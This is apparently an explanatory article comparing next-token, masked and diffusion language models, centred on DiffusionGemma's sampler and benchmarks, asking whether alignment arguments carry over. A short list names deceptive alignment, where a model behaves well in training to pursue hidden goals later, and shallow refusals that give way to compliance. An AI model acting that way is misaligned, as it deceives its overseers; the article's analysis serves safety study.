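# Do alignment arguments about next-token predictors apply to masked and diffusion language models?

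## How next-token, masked and diffusion models write text

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for pieces of text and can write new text by drawing from those probabilities. Most of the well-known ones, including those behind the popular chatbots, write from left to right, adding a word or part of a word at a time. Researchers in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend, developed much of their reasoning about language models with that procedure in mind. A masked language model instead fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. A diffusion language model works on a whole stretch of text at once, starting from blanks or gibberish and turning it into readable text over several passes. In June 2026 Google DeepMind released a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, for anyone to download, so researchers can now test which of the older arguments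 apply to a capable diffusion model.

### Tokens, transformers and training

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; DiffusionGemma's has about 262,000. The network converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer every position in the text updates its vector with information from other positions, an operation called attention. Attention is causal when a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and bidirectional when it can also draw on later ones. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be the same in both cases, and only the set of blocked connections differs. After the last layer, the network outputs, for a given position,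 a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network predicts missing pieces of existing text, often trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. Supervised fine-tuning, a shorter stage, does the same with example prompts and good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable.

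### One token at a time

An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time, each conditioned on all earlier tokens and then fixed. The procedure rests on an identity that holds for any text $x$ of $L$ tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. A network that gets every factor right therefore gives every text the right probability. One network can learn all the factors because each involves the same task, predicting a token from the tokens before it.

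Causal attention makes training efficient. It prevents each position from using the token it has to predict, so one pass over a thousand-token document yields about a thousand predictions, each of which can be compared with the actual next token. During training, the context always comes from the real document rather than from the model's own earlier predictions.

A next-token model generates text in a loop. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens before the draw. The internal vectors for earlier tokens don't depend on later tokens, so the program can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The program can't remove a token after appending it. If the model writes a wrong number,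 it can add a correction, but the wrong number stays in the text and every later token depends on it.

### Filling gaps: BERT

BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, learns mainly by filling gaps in text rather than by predicting the next token. In the procedure described in *BERT* (2018), the training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token, so that "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is □", and the network has to predict "hairy". It swaps another 10% for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Attention is two-way, so the network can use the words on both sides of a gap.

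Masked training produces good representations of text, and developers have used BERT widely for tasks such as classifying sentences and answering questions from a passage. It is less suited to writing text. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), two-way context is "not a natural fit for language modelling", and models with causal attention do better at generating sequences. Part of the problem is that a model writing from left to right has no words on the right to use as context. BERT is also trained on passages with 85% of the tokens still available as context, which is very different from starting with an empty page. Finally, BERT predicts each missing token separately and has no rule for combining those predictions into a probability for a whole sentence, as the product above does for an autoregressive model.

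A small change to the training largely fixes this. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LLaDA by hiding a random share of each text, from none of it to all of it, so that the network is trained on nearly blank texts as often as nearly complete ones. They point out that this seemingly minor difference from BERT makes LLaDA a proper generative model, because its training loss bounds the probability it assigns to whole texts.

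### Diffusion over text

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, a type of model that generates text by starting from masks or noise and removing them over several steps. Researchers took the idea from image generators, which start from random pixels and gradually remove the noise.

The forward process, or corruption process, runs only in training. It corrupts clean text by an amount set by a noise level $t$, which ranges from 0 (the text is intact) to 1 (nothing of it remains). LLaDA replaces each token with a mask with probability $t$, independently of the others. The network learns to predict the original tokens from the corrupted text.

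The reverse process generates text by starting with a fully corrupted canvas, the fixed-length stretch of text that the model works on at once, and moving $t$ from 1 down to 0 in a number of denoising steps. Each denoising step is one pass of the network over the canvas, followed by one update of its tokens. In LLaDA, the network predicts all the masked tokens simultaneously at every step, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and re-masks the rest. When going from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it re-masks a share $s/t$ of the new predictions. In theory, the choice of which to re-mask should be random. Nie and colleagues also tried re-masking the model's least confident predictions, a technique borrowed from image generation.

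The sampler takes several steps, rather than keeping all the guesses from the first pass, because it draws each position separately. The network computes the probabilities for a position from the whole current canvas, but the token drawn at position 1 doesn't affect the draw at position 2 in the same step. Over several steps, the token drawn at one position can affect the draws at others.

How much a later step can repair depends on the type of noise, and there are three main types.

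Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA corrupt text by replacing tokens with a mask token, which marks exactly where the gaps are. Once the sampler has kept a token, it normally doesn't change it. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes such a token as "locked in", even if the words around it later make it wrong.

Uniform-noise diffusion (also called "uniform-state" or "multinomial" diffusion) replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary rather than with a mask token. The network has to work out from context which tokens are noise, so every position can be revised until the last step. BERT's training also included an early form of this, replacing a tenth of the tokens selected for prediction with random ones.

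Continuous diffusion adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens, so the state between steps is a set of vectors. The program turns each vector into a token only at the end, often by choosing the token with the nearest embedding. Dieleman (2026) lists two advantages in *Continuous diffusion language models*: a vector can represent uncertainty about a token, and in theory the method avoids the problem of separate draws, so it could write well in very few steps. However, anyone who wants to follow the process has no text to read until it ends.

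An invented example shows masked and uniform-noise diffusion side by side on an eight-position canvas with four sampling steps. Italics in the right-hand column mark random tokens.

| | Masked diffusion | Uniform-noise diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | *copper seven along Tuesday mild vote if pearl* |
| After step 1 | □ □ dog □ □ the □ □ | *lamp under* dog *nine quickly* the *Rome of* |
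| After step 2 | A old dog □ □ the □ □ | A old dog *blue tax* the *soup they* |
| After step 3 | A old dog slept on the □ □ | An old dog slept on the *gate seldom* |
| After step 4 | A old dog slept on the warm step | An old dog slept on the warm step |

The error occurs in step 2. With "dog" in the third position, "A brown dog" and "An old dog" are both good openings, so the network spreads its probability over "A" and "An" in the first position and over "brown" and "old" in the second. The sampler draws the two positions separately and gets "A" and "old". The masked sampler cannot change either word once it has filled both positions. In the uniform-noise column, the network receives "A old dog" at step 3, and nothing marks "A" as final. It puts most of its probability on "An" for the first position, and the sampler replaces "A" with "An".

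The example is cruder than any real sampler, but it shows that a word near the start of a sentence can depend on later words and can change because of them. This matters for the arguments about left-to-right models.

### A short history

BERT dates from October 2018. The first attempts to apply diffusion to language came in 2021 and used discrete corruption (masks or random tokens), according to Dieleman, who worked on several of the early models. Continuous methods were popular in 2022 and 2023, then nearly disappeared from new research before a strong revival in 2026. LLaDA scaled masked diffusion to 8 billion parameters in 2025. Mercury, from Inception Labs, and Gemini Diffusion, from Google DeepMind, appeared the same year, but both are proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect their weights. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced the model of the same name on 10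 June 2026.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is the best-documented diffusion language model so far, and most of the measurements that bear on safety come from it. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The developers started from a finished autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and trained it further (a warm start). They first trained it to remove uniform noise from blocks of text, then used a form of reinforcement learning that both improved its answers and reduced the number of denoising steps.

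The model writes on a canvas of 256 tokens. The network first reads the prompt with causal attention and stores the resulting vectors in the cache, as an autoregressive model would. The program then fills the canvas with random tokens. In each denoising step, the same network runs over the canvas with two-way attention, so every position can draw on all 256 positions and on the stored prompt vectors.

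In ordinary diffusion sampling, each step depends only on the current canvas. With self-conditioning, the network also receives its predictions from the previous denoising step, in the form of vectors. For each position, the program averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the network just gave them. A small extra network processes this average, and the program adds the result to the embedding of the token now at that position. If the network gave "A" and "An" similar probabilities, the canvas can hold only one of them, but the vector contains a mixture of both.

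Next the sampler updates the canvas. It sharpens the probabilities with a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the schedule, and draws a candidate token for every position. Then it ranks the positions by entropy, which is zero if a single token has all the probability and high if the probability is spread over many tokens. Starting with the lowest entropy, the sampler accepts candidates until the entropies of those already accepted add up to more than 0.1. All the other positions get a new random token.

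A budget of 0.1 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) is tight. A position with 98% on one token and 2% on another has an entropy of about 0.098, which nearly fills the budget. If the split is 99.9% to 0.1%, the entropy is about 0.008, and the sampler can accept thirteen such positions in one step. The positions share a budget because their tokens are drawn separately, which does little harm when each position is almost certain. In the example above, the choice between "A" and "An" was still very uncertain at step 2, so a sampler of this kind would most likely have postponed it.

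Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a study from the same company, stress that the sampler chooses the accepted set from scratch at every step. A position accepted at one step can therefore get a different token or go back to noise at the next. Google's explainer describes the sampler, somewhat loosely, as re-randomising a token when its probability falls below a threshold. In the technical report's algorithm, tokens have no individual thresholds, and whether one survives depends partly on how much of the budget the more certain positions have used.

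When the sampler overwrites a rejected position with a random token, the self-conditioning vector for that position still carries the network's latest predictions. A person who reads only the canvas at that moment sees the random token and misses the model's fairly definite prediction.

DiffusionGemma's sampler sometimes drops tokens it has already accepted, but only a few times in a typical short answer. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded which positions the sampler accepted at each step in 600 generations and counted 4,524 of these reversals. The mean was 7.5 per generation, but the median was only 2, and 220 of the generations had none. The paper describes DiffusionGemma as a masked model, which does not fit the technical report, because the positions the paper counts as returning to masks go back to random tokens.

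The same recordings show the order in which the canvas fills up. Asaria and colleagues compared each token's place in the text with the step at which the sampler first accepted it, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 for no relation. Mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60, so DiffusionGemma has a moderate tendency to work from left to right within the canvas, even though the sampler doesn't require it. Answers in JSON, a rigid data format full of predictable brackets and labels, scored about zero. The measurement is coarse because the sampler often accepts a dozen or two dozen tokens in one step, and tokens accepted in the same step have no meaningful order.

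The loop stops when the average entropy over the canvas is 0.005 or below and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The program then outputs those tokens. The loop can run for at most 48 steps but averages about 12, with fewer for easy problems (about 9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions) and more for hard ones (about 17 on competitive programming). The model therefore produces around 20 tokens per pass of the network, compared with one for a plain autoregressive model.

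Long answers take more than one canvas. Once the loop stops, the network processes the new text with causal attention, the program adds the resulting vectors to the cache, and the model starts on a new canvas of random tokens. In this method, called block diffusion, the model writes each canvas by diffusion and produces the canvases in order from left to right. LLaDA can run in a similar way. Once a canvas is finished, the model cannot change it.

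This mixture matters for the safety arguments because a premise such as "earlier text is fixed before later text exists" fails inside a canvas but holds between canvases. A one-paragraph reply may fit inside a single canvas, where the premise fails, while a long chain of reasoning spans many canvases, so the premise mostly holds. On seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma's answers, including the reasoning it writes beforehand, averaged about 4,000 tokens, or some sixteen canvases written in strict order.

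### The arguments at issue

Five lines of reasoning about language models lean, to different degrees, on left-to-right generation.

- The simulator framing treats a pretrained model as a rule for continuing text, and assigns goals and beliefs to the characters that appear in the text (the simulacra) rather than to the model.
- The argument from myopia holds that training on next-token prediction rewards only the present prediction, so that a model has no incentive to steer the text for the sake of later ones.
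- The case for monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer, is that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that people can read, as Engels and colleagues set out.
- The argument about deceptive alignment, or scheming, holds that a model with goals of its own and an understanding of its training could behave well in training in order to pursue those goals later.
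- The argument about shallow refusals holds that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so that a model which has got past them without refusing tends to go on and comply.

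## Masked training as next-token training in every order

Masked diffusion training is closely related to next-token training. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA learns to predict tokens in every possible order, including left to right, and its training loss exactly matches that of next-token training across all those orders. The equivalence does not hold when the sampler fills several positions at a time, and it does not fully apply to DiffusionGemma, which uses random tokens instead of masks.

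### The two losses

A loss is the number that training pushes down. For a single prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. It is zero if the network gave that token all the probability, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Taking logarithms turns the product in the chain rule into a sum, so the next-token loss for a text $x$ of $L$ tokens is

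$$-\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} -\log p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

For masked diffusion, the training program picks a noise level $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and scores the network on the hidden tokens only:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly hidden text, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, one over noise levels and the other over which tokens are hidden. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the part after the fraction is BERT's loss, and that the factor $1/t$ corrects for the share of tokens hidden. A text with 90% of its tokens hidden yields nine times as many predictions as one with 10% hidden, and dividing by $t$ cancels the difference.

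### A three-token sentence

If each word is one token, a model can fill in the sentence "dogs chase cats" in six orders. In the order "cats", "dogs", "chase", it predicts "cats" with all three words masked, then "dogs" given "cats", then "chase" given both. The six orders contain eighteen predictions, but only twelve are different because some occur in two orders. For example, the model predicts "chase" from the other two words whether it fills in "cats" or "dogs" first.

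The masked loss contains the same twelve terms. The weight of each is the probability of its masking pattern, multiplied by $1/t$ and averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1. The program hides all three words with probability $t^3$, which becomes $t^2$ and averages 1/3. It hides only one particular pair with probability $t^2(1-t)$, which becomes $t(1-t)$ and averages 1/6. It hides only one particular word with probability $t(1-t)^2$, which becomes $(1-t)^2$ and averages 1/3.

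| Prediction | How many of this kind | Weight of each in the masked loss | Share of the six orders that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word from a blank page | 3 | 1/3 | 2 of 6 (the word comes first) |
| A word from one other word | 6 | 1/6 | 1 of 6 |
| A word from both other words | 3 | 1/3 | 2 of 6 (the word comes last) |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the masked loss equals the next-token loss averaged over all six orders. Left-to-right training uses only three of the twelve predictions, one from each row. The columns agree because of the factor $1/t$. Without it, the weights would be 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, and a prediction made with every word masked would count three times as much as a prediction made with only one word masked.

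Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved the equality for texts of any length. They also trained the same small network with each of four mathematically equal versions of the loss, including the explicit average over orders. On WikiText2, a standard test set, the four networks reached perplexities between 38.3 and 40.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Ou and colleagues attributed the differences to noise in training on finite data.

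Uria and colleagues proposed the average over orders as a training objective in 2014. Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues (2021) connected it to masked diffusion in *Autoregressive Diffusion Models*, describing the result as a collection of BERTs, one for each possible number of hidden tokens. In these terms, BERT's own training covers only the narrow part of the collection where most of the text is visible.

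A matching result holds for sampling, which in theory runs in infinitely many tiny steps in masked diffusion. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, observed that the network affects what fills a mask but not when, and that every remaining mask is equally likely to be filled next. Exact sampling therefore means picking a mask at random, filling it, and repeating. The noise level isn't needed separately, because it can be worked out from the number of masks left. Zheng and colleagues suggest that "masked language models" would be a better name for the whole family.

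They also showed that, with unlimited capacity, the best possible masked network reproduces the true probabilities of the data for every set of visible tokens, including the set of exactly those to the left. A perfect masked model run from left to right would therefore be a perfect next-token model. Both kinds of training have the same target distribution of text, which is what matters for the simulator framing.

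Real networks fall short of this, and training on every order makes their predictions worse. On text8, a test of character-by-character prediction, Hoogeboom's any-order model needed 1.43 bits per character, while a comparable transformer trained on a single order needed 1.35. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor would get the same total in every order, so the gap comes from what the any-order network failed to learn. For a canvas of $L$ positions, it has to learn $L \times 2^{L-1}$ different predictions (twelve when $L$ is 3), compared with $L$ for a left-to-right model, and some problems are much harder in one order than in another.

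### Tokens drawn in the same step

Filling one blank at a time takes as many network passes as next-token generation, which defeats the purpose of using diffusion. In practice, the sampler fills several positions per step and draws each token independently.

Suppose a language contains only two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 50%. Given two blanks, a perfect network assigns 50% each to "New" and "Los" in the first position, and 50% each to "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the sampler fills both positions in one step, it chooses each word independently of the other.

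| Pair | In the language | Both positions in one step | One position at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% | 0% |

When the sampler fills both positions at once, half the output is impossible in the language. When it fills one position at a time, it draws "New", for example, then runs the network again, and the network now gives "York" a probability of 100%. Either position can go first.

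More training can't fix this, because the network has made no mistake. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error of a parallel step into a part due to wrong predictions and a part due to treating the positions as unrelated. The second part is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(x^S \mid c)\ \Big\|\ \prod_{i \in S} q(x^i \mid c)\right)$$

where $q$ is the true distribution, $c$ is the visible text, $S$ is the set of positions filled in the step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The network doesn't appear in the formula at all. For the two cities it comes to $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, and for a single position it is always zero. *ParallelBench* (2025) derives a corresponding floor on the error that no model can get below if it fills the positions together.

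Choosing the most likely token in each position doesn't reliably help either. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a case in which "Harry Wars" becomes the most likely output of a parallel step. To see how that can happen, using invented numbers, suppose the possible texts are "Harry Potter" (35%), "Harry Styles" (25%) and "Star Wars" (40%). The most likely first word is "Harry", at 60%, and the most likely second word is "Wars", at 40%. A sampler that takes the top choice in both positions would always write "Harry Wars".

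How much this matters depends on which positions the sampler fills together. In Hoogeboom's text8 experiment, an algorithm chose when in the process to fill many positions at once, and cutting the number of steps from 250 to 20 raised the bits per character only from 1.43 to 1.51. Most current samplers limit the effect by filling the positions where the network is most confident.

The error in the formula above can never exceed the sum of the positions' entropies with the largest one left out, and DiffusionGemma's entropy budget keeps that sum to 0.1 nats or less. In the two-city example each position has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler would accept one and re-randomise the other, and at the next step "York" would almost always follow "New". This guarantee depends on the network's probabilities being accurate, however, and the sampler sharpens them before it measures their entropy, so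 it can fill more positions together than the unsharpened probabilities would allow. After a dozen steps, for example, the temperature is about 0.7, which turns a 90–10 split into roughly 96–4 and halves its entropy.

### Orders that disagree

If a network's predictions are consistent, the order of filling in doesn't affect the result, provided the sampler fills one position at a time. But a masked network's predictions may be inconsistent. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two-word sentences made of "yes" and "no". A network gives "yes" a 90% chance of being the second word, and a 90% chance of being the first word when the second is "yes", so filling in the second word first gives "yes yes" a probability of 81%. The same network gives "yes" a 10% chance of being the first word, and a 10% chance of being the second when the first is "yes", so filling in the first word first gives the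 same sentence a probability of 1%.

A left-to-right model can't be inconsistent in this way because it supplies only as many numbers as are needed to fix the probability of every text. With two positions and two possible words, there are four sentences. Their probabilities sum to 1, so three numbers determine all four. A next-token model supplies exactly three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked network supplies six, because it also predicts the second word when both positions are masked and the first word given each possible second word. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) makes the general argument. For a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and texts of length $L$, a full set of probabilities has $|V|^L - 1$ free numbers. A next-token model provides exactly that many, so it is consistent even before training, while a masked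 model provides far more.

The extra conditional probabilities that a masked model learns can be inconsistent with any joint distribution. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (2021) gives an example in which the second token almost determines the first, but the first carries no information about the second. No joint distribution allows this, because if one token depends on another, the other also depends on it.

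Training discourages such contradictions because real text has one distribution, which gives a text the same probability in every order. The inconsistency therefore comes from imperfect learning, whereas the "New Angeles" problem would remain even in a perfect network. Ou and colleagues expect a trained network to generally give different probabilities in different orders, but they suggest this could help, because the network resembles an ensemble of models, which may be more robust than a single one.

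The disagreement complicates arguments about "the distribution that the model has learned". At a given temperature, the weights of a next-token model assign one probability to each text, whereas the probability under a masked model also depends on the rule that decides which blank to fill next. *DUEL* (2026) stresses that one trained network gives a different distribution for each such rule, and that the usual loss assumes a uniformly random order, which no large masked diffusion model uses when it generates text. Any safety evaluation of such a model therefore tests the weights together with a particular sampler.

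### Changing a token after writing it

Plain masked diffusion can't revise a token because of how it is trained. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that the forward process never turns a mask back into a word, so the reverse process has no examples of turning a word back into a mask. The loss also ignores visible tokens. As *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) points out, this means the network gets no direct training in recognising when a visible token is wrong.

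DiffusionGemma's loss, from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, covers every position on the canvas:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{256} \log p(x^i \mid x_t, z_t, H)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy canvas, $z_t$ is the set of self-conditioning vectors, and $H$ is the stored prompt and earlier canvases. Nothing marks which tokens are random, so the network has to predict the right token at every position, including positions that already hold it.

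The proof by Ou and colleagues applies to masks and does not carry over to this loss. If labels showed which tokens were random, the network could ignore those tokens, and the task would be the masked one again. Without labels, it has to infer which tokens are random while predicting from the context. The probability of a text also takes a different form. When the sampler draws each position once, the probability along a given order is a product of $L$ factors. If the sampler can redraw positions, many sequences of draws lead to the same final text, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

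But revision doesn't require random-token noise. Remasking turns some finished tokens back into masks so that the network can predict them again with more context. Kuleshov and colleagues report its effect on MAUVE, a text-quality score where higher is better. With 4,096 steps, a masked model with remasking scored 0.66, compared with 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

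### Canvas length as a dial

Block diffusion puts the two kinds of model on one scale. It applies the chain rule to canvases instead of tokens:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^b \mid x^1, \dots, x^{b-1})$$

where $x^b$ is now the whole of canvas number $b$. If one canvas holds the entire text, this is ordinary diffusion. If each canvas holds a single token, the model predicts one masked token from everything before it, which is next-token prediction. A canvas of one position leaves no order to choose, no second position to fill in parallel and nothing on the right to attend to.

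Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested the short end of this scale in *Block Diffusion*. An autoregressive model reached a perplexity of 22.88 on a standard set of news sentences. A block diffusion model with canvases of length one should have matched it, but its perplexity was as high as 25.56. The gap came from the random noise level, which left the single token in each canvas visible half the time on average, so the network had half as many predictions to learn from. When they changed the schedule to hide the token every time, the perplexity fell to 22.88, matching the autoregressive model. With longer canvases, the loss becomes a looser bound on the probability of the text.

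Among open models, Kuleshov and colleagues list canvas lengths of 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma. The canvas length determines how much of a reply the model writes in strict order, and therefore how far a premise about left-to-right generation applies. Developers often choose the length to keep the graphics processors busy.

*Set Diffusion* (2026) replaces strict blocks with arbitrary sets of token positions. In *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, Hong, Lee and Ye (2026) treat next-token, masked and block diffusion models as different choices of generation order, then train a model that learns its own order.

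### Five differences that come apart

"Diffusion" is too coarse a label for testing a safety argument, because it bundles together five properties that developers can vary largely independently.

- Order is the sequence in which positions get their tokens. Zheng's exact sampler fills blanks in random order but only one at a time, so it differs from next-token generation in order without adding parallel draws or revision.
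- Parallel choice means drawing several tokens in one step without letting any of them depend on the others. The sampler controls how much of this happens, and can reduce it to nothing with the same weights.
- Revision is the ability to replace a token after writing it. Random-token noise builds it in, remasking adds it to masked models, and in block diffusion it stops at the edge of the canvas.
- Two-way attention is usual in masked diffusion but not essential: *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) introduces masked diffusion models with causal attention, and Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, separate the choice of attention from the choice of order so that they can compare the two fairly.
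- Vectors carried between steps, such as DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning, are absent from plain masked diffusion. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens*, feeding such vectors back shifts probability from "Harry Wars" to "Harry Potter", so they can also repair some of the damage from parallel choice.

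## What diffusion language models can do

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma scores lower than the original but writes about seven times as fast. It still solves about two thirds of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, so there is a capable diffusion model to which the safety arguments could apply. However, most strong open diffusion models began as autoregressive models, so it is harder to tell which of their behaviours come from diffusion.

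### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on twenty benchmarks. The table shows four of them: AIME 2026 (competition mathematics for strong American school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Tau2 Retail (simulated customer service, in which the model must carry out tasks). Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

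| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| Tau2 Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | – | – |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 204 (303 with multi-token prediction) | 600 | 375 |

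In multi-token prediction, a small helper network guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass.

The second column is possible because DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as Gemma 4, so anyone can load its weights into the original program and generate one token at a time with causal attention. The resulting scores fall between those of the other two setups on all but one of the twenty benchmarks. On AIME, running left to right recovers 15 of the 19 points that separate DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, so most of that loss comes from generating by diffusion rather than from the extra training. On LiveCodeBench it recovers only 2 of 8 points, which suggests that the extra training caused more of the loss there. Differences in answer length complicate the comparison, because longer reasoning tends to help. Over seven benchmarks, the answers averaged about 4,000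 tokens in diffusion mode, 5,200 left to right and 7,200 for Gemma 4.

The DeepMind team ran all these tests itself, including those on the two rival diffusion models. Mercury 2 is a proprietary model from Inception Labs, of unknown size, which the team tested through a public interface. It beats DiffusionGemma on all three benchmarks the table reports for it, and matches or beats Gemma 4 on two of them. LLaDA 2.1 Flash is an open model with 100 billion parameters, and some of its results look wrong. The team recorded 45.0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 6.8 on a multilingual version of it. Those scores are hard to believe for a model that scores 80 on AIME, and a fault in the prompts or the marking seems more likely.

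LLaDA 2.1's developers report more even results. In *LLaDA2.1* (2026), the model's fast mode, which DeepMind tested, averages 72.3 on the developers' own set of benchmarks, compared with 73.1 for Qwen3 30B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba. A slower mode raises the average to 73.5 but cuts the tokens per pass from 5.9 to 3.6.

The speeds are only roughly comparable. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor with 8-bit numbers. LLaDA 2.1 ran on eight newer processors with 16-bit numbers, which are slower to compute with. Inception Labs has not disclosed what hardware Mercury 2 ran on.

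### Speed depends on the number of users

When a model writes for a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and its arithmetic units sit largely idle. A pass that produces one token has to fetch nearly as much as a pass that produces several. DiffusionGemma puts the idle units to work on 256 positions at once. On the report's figures, one of its denoising steps takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 tokens on average:

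$$\frac{19.74\ \text{tokens}}{0.01356\ \text{seconds}} \approx 1{,}456\ \text{tokens per second}$$

This is 7.1 times the speed of plain Gemma 4 and 4.8 times its speed with multi-token prediction. The gain is less than twentyfold because the processor takes about 3.2 times as long to run a pass over 256 positions as a pass for one token. Part of the extra time comes from Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 128 small sub-networks and sends each token to only 8 of them, but a full canvas uses about 84, so the processor has to fetch more weights.

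A busy server groups many users' requests into one pass, so each fetch of the weights serves all of them and the arithmetic units are no longer idle. DiffusionGemma's extra arithmetic then slows it down, because it processes 256 positions for every 20 or so tokens it produces, or about thirteen positions per token. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction starts to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma. The DeepMind team had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for large groups of requests, so the threshold could move up.

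Diffusion models therefore suit people who run a model on their own machine and applications that need fast answers. A chatbot company with heavy traffic has less reason to switch.

### Warm starts

DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4, which could already hold conversations and reason, and was then trained on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4 was. At first it couldn't denoise text at all. It learned to give good short answers fairly quickly, but long reasoning took much more training because the model kept stuttering and getting stuck in loops.

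Many other developers have also started from an autoregressive model. Dream 7B began as Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and its developers trained it on only about 0.6 trillion more. SDAR began as Qwen3. LLaDA 2.0 also began as an autoregressive model (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA MoE v2*). The original LLaDA did not, so the family name doesn't show whether a model began this way.

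The main reason is cost. An influential earlier estimate held that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 small models to check this. For each type of model they fitted a curve

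$$\mathcal{L}(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the lowest loss the type can reach with compute $C$, and $\alpha$ is a small negative number. They then compared the compute that two types need for the same loss. With $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a diffusion model that works on the whole text at once reaches a loss of about 2.8 nats per token. An autoregressive model gets there with about $7.8 \times 10^{18}$, so the ratio is 12.8.

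| Type of diffusion model | Compute relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with the usual bound | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored in the order the sampler uses | 12.8 |
| Canvases of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Canvases of 32, with a separate network for finished text | 7.8 |
| Canvases of 8, with the separate network | 4.6 |
| Canvases of 4, with the separate network | 3.0 |

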